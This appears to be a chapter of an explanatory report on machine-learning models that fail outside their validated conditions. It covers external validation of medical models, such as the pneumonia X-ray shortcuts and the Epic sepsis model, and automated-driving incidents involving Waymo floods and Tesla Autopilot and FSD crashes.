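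## Hospital studies: models evaluated at new sites

A model can also end up being used outside the conditions it was validated for when a new customer installs it. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays may have sicker patients, different scanners or different routines from the hospitals where the developers tested it. Medical researchers study this through *external validation*, testing a model built at some hospitals on patients from others. *Internal validation* uses new patients from the original hospitals.

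Most of these studies report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Hospitals can differ in three ways that matter here, and each has a counterpart for the lane detector:

| What differs | Example in a hospital | Counterpart for the lane detector |
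|---|---|---|
| Patients | More people with several illnesses | More driving in heavy rain |
| Equipment | A scanner from another manufacturer | A camera mounted half a metre lower |
| Clinical practice | Doctors start treatment before the model gives an alert | Yellow lines override the white ones |

Models usually make more errors with new patients or equipment. A change in medical practice can make a prediction useless even though it is still correct. This is the closest medical equivalent to accurately detecting a white line in roadworks.

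### Why medicine publishes more of this evidence

Hospitals already keep most of the records needed to validate a model. They store the model's inputs and, later, the patient's outcome, so researchers can compare the two without changing anyone's care. A single product may run at hundreds of hospitals, some of which employ researchers who don't work for the vendor.

A carmaker's logs may contain every position the lane detector reported, but they rarely include an independent record of where the lane lines were. The carmaker also decides who sees the logs. In aviation, regulators are still writing the rules for ML components, so few are probably in service to compare.

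Many medical models still reach hospitals without such a test, as the audit of device summaries suggests.

### Equipment that reveals the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

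| Trained on | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had the highest AUC, 0.931, on a test set that mixed the two. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could do well on the mixed set by recognising which hospital an image came from.

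Consider a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Its AUC is the share of correctly ranked pairs, where each pair has one image with pneumonia and one without, and a tie counts as half. In about 73% of pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

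A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The researchers later discovered that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

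Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia model used such clues by building training sets that all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

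This is the strongest part of the study because little changed except how well an image's hospital predicted pneumonia. When the hospital was a good predictor, the model did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but in the two unbalanced cases the gap between the second and third columns is too large to be chance.

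The result also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of equipment from those of patients. The scanner left a recognisable mark on the image, but the mark was useful only because the hospitals had different patients. Labelling also differed, because the researchers counted a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other sources used.

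DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 appeared accurate but relied on features unrelated to the disease and did worse at new hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model and different patients

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

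In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results. In about 38,500 hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

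Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low, which suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It could not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold, though tuning might have raised it.

Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly about what counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. It is similarly ambiguous whether the lane detector's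 output in roadworks counts as correct.

The definition of sepsis can change a model's measured performance considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions was used. The number of visits classed as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the definitions.

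In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

Version 2, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems after each had made this adjustment. It compared the sites at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

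| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than the original at every site, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The sites still varied widely. Michigan and Emory use the same product, but Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis already present on admission than sepsis that develops during a long stay.

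The mix of easy and difficult cases probably contributes too. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only about 0.3% of those involved sepsis under the definition that gave an AUC of 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A hospital with many short visits can therefore report a high AUC even if its model performs poorly on patients who stay. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and 30 hours in Oregon.

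Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2 scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the study excluded them. The AUC of 0.82 therefore does not measure the model's performance on those patients. If the laboratory returned blood counts faster, more of these patients would fall within the model's operating limits.

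### When a correct prediction comes too late

Zech and colleagues mention that clinical practice can undermine a model that detects pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube, and a model can learn to look for the tube. On a ward, the model would often be right about patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, but in an emergency department it could miss an untreated pneumothorax because there is no tube.

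The original Epic model had a similar problem, which Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. They had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) in 85% of the cases. The researchers evaluated the same model with three different cut-off times:

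| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until a doctor ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score, which then correctly "predicted" what the doctor already suspected. The 2021 validation suggests the same problem. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. For the other 660, the alert was correct but probably added little.

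Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because prediction is harder early in a stay, when the model has less data. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that difficulty accounts for about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop. The remaining drop of about 0.06 may reflect the Epic model's reliance on doctors' decisions.

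This case closely resembles the roadworks example, but the car there is in immediate danger, while a late sepsis alert about a patient already being treated mostly wastes time. The greater danger is that a hospital will see an AUC of 0.87 and rely on the model to find patients its staff have missed.

Version 2 appears to depend less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The results at Mass General Brigham were less clear. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC stayed the same when Dutta and colleagues stopped counting scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but dropped to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order.

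Clinical practice also affects which patients are labeled as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whose sepsis nobody treats, the alert is counted as a false alarm. The alerts were live at all four sites, so they may also have prompted some of the orders that later made them count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff.

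### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A field study in Thailand shows how the same output can have different consequences in different clinics. Google had built a system that detects retinal damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they watched nurses use the system and interviewed them (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

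Nurses previously emailed most photographs to a specialist and waited one to two weeks for a result. The new system could produce a result during the visit, but its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

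The rejections were arguably correct, since a dark or blurred photograph can hide signs of disease. As with runtime monitors, they had drawbacks, and here much of the burden fell on patients. Under the study's rules, anyone with a rejected photograph was sent to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Nurses were frustrated when a photograph was rejected and they believed the eye was healthy.

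In response, Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records and referred only patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This changed what happened after a rejection without making the system accept worse images. Beede also argued that developers should train such systems to cope with variations in lighting.

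In a later prospective trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system did about as well as retina specialists in Thailand's screening programme. It found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Image quality remained a problem, and Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports image rejection rates of 8% to 39%.

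A high detection rate can be misleading if it leaves out rejected photographs. Suppose a system detects 91% of disease cases in the photographs it accepts but rejects 21% of all photographs. Of 100 patients with the disease, it accepts photographs from 79 and detects the disease in about 72. Whether the other 21 are diagnosed depends on what the clinic does after the rejection.

### Which hospitals, and how much harm

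Large university hospitals are likely to appear in these studies more often than small rural ones, because the sites were not chosen at random and a hospital needs data scientists to validate a model. By August 2025, 95 organisations used version 2 of the sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues studied four. The range of 0.82 to 0.92 could well be wider among the rest.

Moving a model to a new hospital also changes the patients, equipment and practice at the same time. Version 2 complicates the comparison further because every site adjusted it, so researchers were comparing four slightly different models. Researchers could separate the causes better by running one frozen model alongside a locally trained reference model at each site, as in the driving tests, and by scanning the same patients on two machines where that is safe.

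Evidence of harm is much harder to find in this literature than evidence of error. *MIT Technology Review*'s 2020 article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* pointed out that US and European approval rules focused on accuracy and didn't explicitly require a medical AI to improve patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and the AUC is the same whether a missed patient recovers or dies. Kamran and colleagues cite one study of patient care after a hospital began using the original sepsis model. In it, Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner than before.

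## Incidents and recalls in automated driving

Crash investigators have to work back from an accident to determine what the software detected and whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for.

In the United States, much of the public record comes from two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't require them.

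### A robotaxi that slowed down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio. The car was empty and nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA, describes a car that detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and continued at reduced speed. The flooded section was impassable. The defect, according to Waymo, is that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow down but not stop when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross. A car that enters such water can lose control.

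The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles capable of driving without a person. Waymo owns them all, and none had to go to a garage. On the day of the incident, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company submitted the recall form on 6 May, while it was still developing a final remedy.

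The car detected the water correctly but responded wrongly, which makes the flood one of the closest real cases to the lane detector in the roadworks. The comparison is limited because Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty, so the filing doesn't show whether a learned component or a hand-written rule kept the car moving. The word "potentially" also matters, because the car may have recognised the water without being able to judge its depth. Slowing down is a sensible response to a shallow puddle, since a car that stopped for every sheet of water would block traffic whenever it rained.

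It is less clear that the car was outside its ODD. Waymo narrowed the ODD only after the incident, and probably wouldn't have needed to if it had already excluded that road in that weather. More likely, the car was inside an ODD that Waymo had drawn too widely. Six months earlier, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) had listed rain among the conditions its cars already handled. But a limit on rain doesn't cover standing water, which also depends on drainage and the height of the road, and can remain after the rain stops. That would explain why Waymo changed its maps as well as its weather rules.

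Only Waymo could have acted on the risk beforehand. It had the weather forecasts and the maps, and there was no driver or passenger in the car to notice the water.

### Cars stuck in San Francisco

Floods stopped Waymo's cars again on 18 November 2026, when a storm hit San Francisco. The company paused its service there (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026) after several robotaxis couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). On Oak Street, water coming out of manhole covers had flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026).

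Unlike the car in San Antonio, this one stopped, which kept it out of the water but made it an obstacle for everyone else. Its stop isn't evidence that Waymo had fixed the defect from April, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads and a car may behave differently on a city street.

The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a registry of incidents, includes Waymo's statement that it had tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The cars still on the road all met the same problem that morning.

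Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. A pause like this doesn't depend on a car recognising a flood, but it also removes service from streets that stay dry.

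ABC News mentions another case even closer to the lane detector. Earlier in November, California temporarily banned Waymo's cars from freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which three driverless cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. ABC News doesn't report what the cars had detected. They may have missed the cones, or located the usual lane markings correctly and followed them into the closed area.

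### Two trucks in Florida

Two fatal crashes in Florida involved Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. SAE International classes such systems as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a crash on US Highway 27A near Williston on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph in clear weather on a dry road when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed its driver. Investigators calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond, but neither the Tesla's driver nor its software braked.

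Autopilot's lane-keeping output was apparently correct, since the car was still in its lane when it hit the trailer, but its picture of the scene was wrong because the software failed to identify the truck. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers of automated systems and several suppliers, and none had designed its automatic emergency braking to respond to crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. On a test track, a Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes but didn't respond effectively to vehicles that crossed or turned in front of it. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Missing the truck was therefore an error about the scene, but it was consistent with the system's requirements and its behavior in tests.

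Tesla had stated limits on where drivers should use Autopilot, but the owner's manual and the software didn't agree about them.

| Where the limit appeared | What it permitted |
|---|---|
| Owner's manual | Autosteer on freeways and on highways that cars enter and leave by ramps |
| Software, on State Road 24 (two lanes, no divider) | Autopilot at up to 5 mph above the speed limit |
| Software, on US-27A (four lanes, with side roads) | Autopilot at up to 90 mph |

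US-27A was outside the limits in the manual because vehicles could turn onto or across it from side roads, yet the software classed it as a "preferred roadway". Once the speed control was on, Autosteer was available wherever the system detected lane markings. Accurate detection of painted lines therefore helped make Autopilot available on a road with crossing traffic, which Autopilot wasn't designed to detect.

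Although the driver could have learned Autopilot's limits from the manual, Tesla was better placed to act on them because its software already used satellite positioning, map data and speed signs to identify the type of road. The system also detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active during the trip.

In Delray Beach on 1 March 2019, a truck came out of a private driveway at about 11 mph, and a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph went under its trailer, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The car's driver died. Neither he nor Autopilot had braked or tried to steer away, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash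 report* (2020) reported that the five-mile stretch of highway had about 34 intersections and private driveways.

In both cases, the NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of a car driver who relied too much on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor each time. For Delray Beach, it added that Tesla had failed to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and that NHTSA had not developed a way to check that manufacturers do this.

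### Who should enforce the domain?

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems include safeguards that limit use to the conditions the systems were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they had done so.

The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) quotes Tesla's reply that "ODD limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides which environment is acceptable. By February 2021, the NTSB had classified Tesla's response as unacceptable and the other manufacturers' responses as acceptable.

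Tesla's position has some logic. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road everywhere, and an attentive driver could have braked for either truck. Banning the system on all roads with side turnings would also disable it on long, empty stretches where it may be useful. But drivers can choose a suitable environment only if they know what the system can't do, and watching a car follow its lane faultlessly for half an hour doesn't show them how it responds to a crossing truck. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. It is also hard for Tesla to argue that no limits apply, because it had set some in its own manual.

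NHTSA replied that it had no plans for a specific verification method, but would use its enforcement powers if it found "any incidents in which a system did not perform as designed". This is a poor test for the hazard at Williston, where NHTSA had found that the system performed as designed. In its broader enforcement guidance, the agency tells manufacturers to account for foreseeable misuse. NHTSA later pursued the matter on that basis, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks to Autosteer.

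In its letter, the NTSB attributes the Delray Beach crash to Tesla's lack of safeguards and NHTSA's inaction. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to certain types of road, it would probably have been off on that highway. The driver might then have paid more attention, but nobody can know whether he would have seen the truck in time.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

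Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA has been investigating it since October 2024 because of crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the findings up to March 2026.

FSD detects the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is poor. NHTSA reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and found that the monitor had missed common conditions such as glare or had warned the driver only just before impact. In crashes revealed by Tesla's answers to the agency, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

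Perception seems to have failed in these cases, unlike in the San Antonio flood. Even so, a vision model may work roughly as trained when the sun blinds its camera. If no vehicle is visible in the image, the model may classify the road as empty. Only a monitor or another kind of sensor could reveal that this output matches the image but not the actual scene.

It's hard to tell whether the crashes happened inside FSD's stated domain. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe which visibility conditions reduce the system's abilities, which make it disengage, and which it can't recognise, as well as how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A complete answer would supply much of what belongs in a written ODD. If Tesla applies its argument about Autopilot to FSD, the driver is supposed to decide when visibility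 is too poor.

According to the NHTSA letter, the reported circumstances suggest that drivers may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. A driver can see glare through the windscreen but can't tell from that how much the cameras have lost. Tesla probably knew more than drivers did. It had given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, though the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

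Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and six more incidents. This stage could provide the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in TTNews. The investigation was still open in August, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

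### The case for widening the domain

Restricting the domain has drawbacks. In its October 2025 post, Waymo argues that people need reliable transport most in winter, which is when a cautious operator would keep its cars off the road. Cars will also cross the boundary of a narrow domain more often, and each time they must stop or hand over control, which can itself cause trouble, as on Oak Street. A robotaxi that could judge the depth of the water and turn round would be more useful than one that stops in front of it.

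Waymo describes four steps towards driving in snow. It first studied conditions ranging from a light dusting to a whiteout, driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It then adapted its system, which uses cameras, radar and LiDAR. Heating elements help keep the sensors clear, and the software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road so that the car can adjust its speed and braking. Waymo validates the system on public roads, on closed tracks where cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation. It expands the service only after this validation, with guidelines on when cars may operate in local conditions.

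The order of these steps is sound, because the evidence is supposed to come before the wider domain. Training on snow is also likely to help, since in the weather tests by Shapiro and colleagues unfamiliarity cost a model more in snow than in fog, in rain or at night. But Waymo gives no test results in the post, only the statement that it has driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. A common rule of thumb shows how little that can establish alone. If cars drive *n* miles without a crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

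3 / *n* crashes per mile

If Waymo had driven 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash in about 17,000 miles, which would be very bad for a human driver. Waymo therefore has to rely heavily on simulation and track tests, which are convincing only if they reproduce how snow affects the sensors and other drivers.

Tesla aims to improve its cameras' performance so that poor visibility matters less. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said it had developed a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. If this is right, glare no longer needs to be outside the operational design domain. The public evidence is weaker than Waymo's because it consists mainly of that statement. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla which cars had the feature and what its tests had shown.

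Whether to widen or restrict a domain depends partly on how much warning the system gets. Meteorologists can forecast a snowstorm, and a map shows whether a road has side turnings, so a company can enforce those limits before a journey or as the car approaches a junction. Dust or reflected sunlight can appear within seconds. The driver would then have to take over just as conditions become difficult, so better sensors are a stronger option for glare than for the crossing trucks in Florida. A company may eventually want to widen the domain in both cases, but it can enforce the narrower one in the meantime, as Waymo did after San Antonio.

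### What case reports cannot show

Investigators can reconstruct a crash in great detail and still not know what output the machine-learning component produced. Only Tesla could retrieve the Williston car's recorded data, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse such data without the manufacturer. Waymo wrote the account of its own flood incident. In both cases, the company with the most at stake supplied the evidence on whether the output was correct.

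Case reports also reveal very little about how often the hazard occurs, because people write them only after something has gone wrong. If a driver uses Autopilot on a road with side turnings and no truck appears, there is no report. The recall form's statement that 100% of the 3,791 vehicles had the defect doesn't fill this gap. It means that they all ran the affected software, not that they would all meet a flood. To estimate a rate, investigators would need figures that none of these reports contains:

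| Incident | Figure needed |
|---|---|
| San Antonio flood | Flooded roads that Waymo's cars met, and how often they stopped or turned back |
| Freeway construction zone | Construction zones that the cars passed or avoided correctly |
| Williston and Delray Beach | Miles driven with Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic |
| FSD in poor visibility | Miles driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust |

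Without such figures, even a striking share of crashes is uninformative. Suppose that 8 out of 10 crashes with a driver-assistance system happened outside its ODD. If 80% of the driving was also outside the ODD, the system was no more dangerous there. If only 10% was, the crash rate outside was 36 times the rate inside:

(8 / 0.10) ÷ (2 / 0.90) = 36

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. In a June 2026 letter citing a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Even an accurate average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Waymo argues from its own data that its cars are safer per mile than human drivers,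 as The Next Web notes, and that can be true while they handle floods badly, because floods make up a tiny share of the miles.

In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with automated systems switched on. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was in control. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but not its crash rate in fog.
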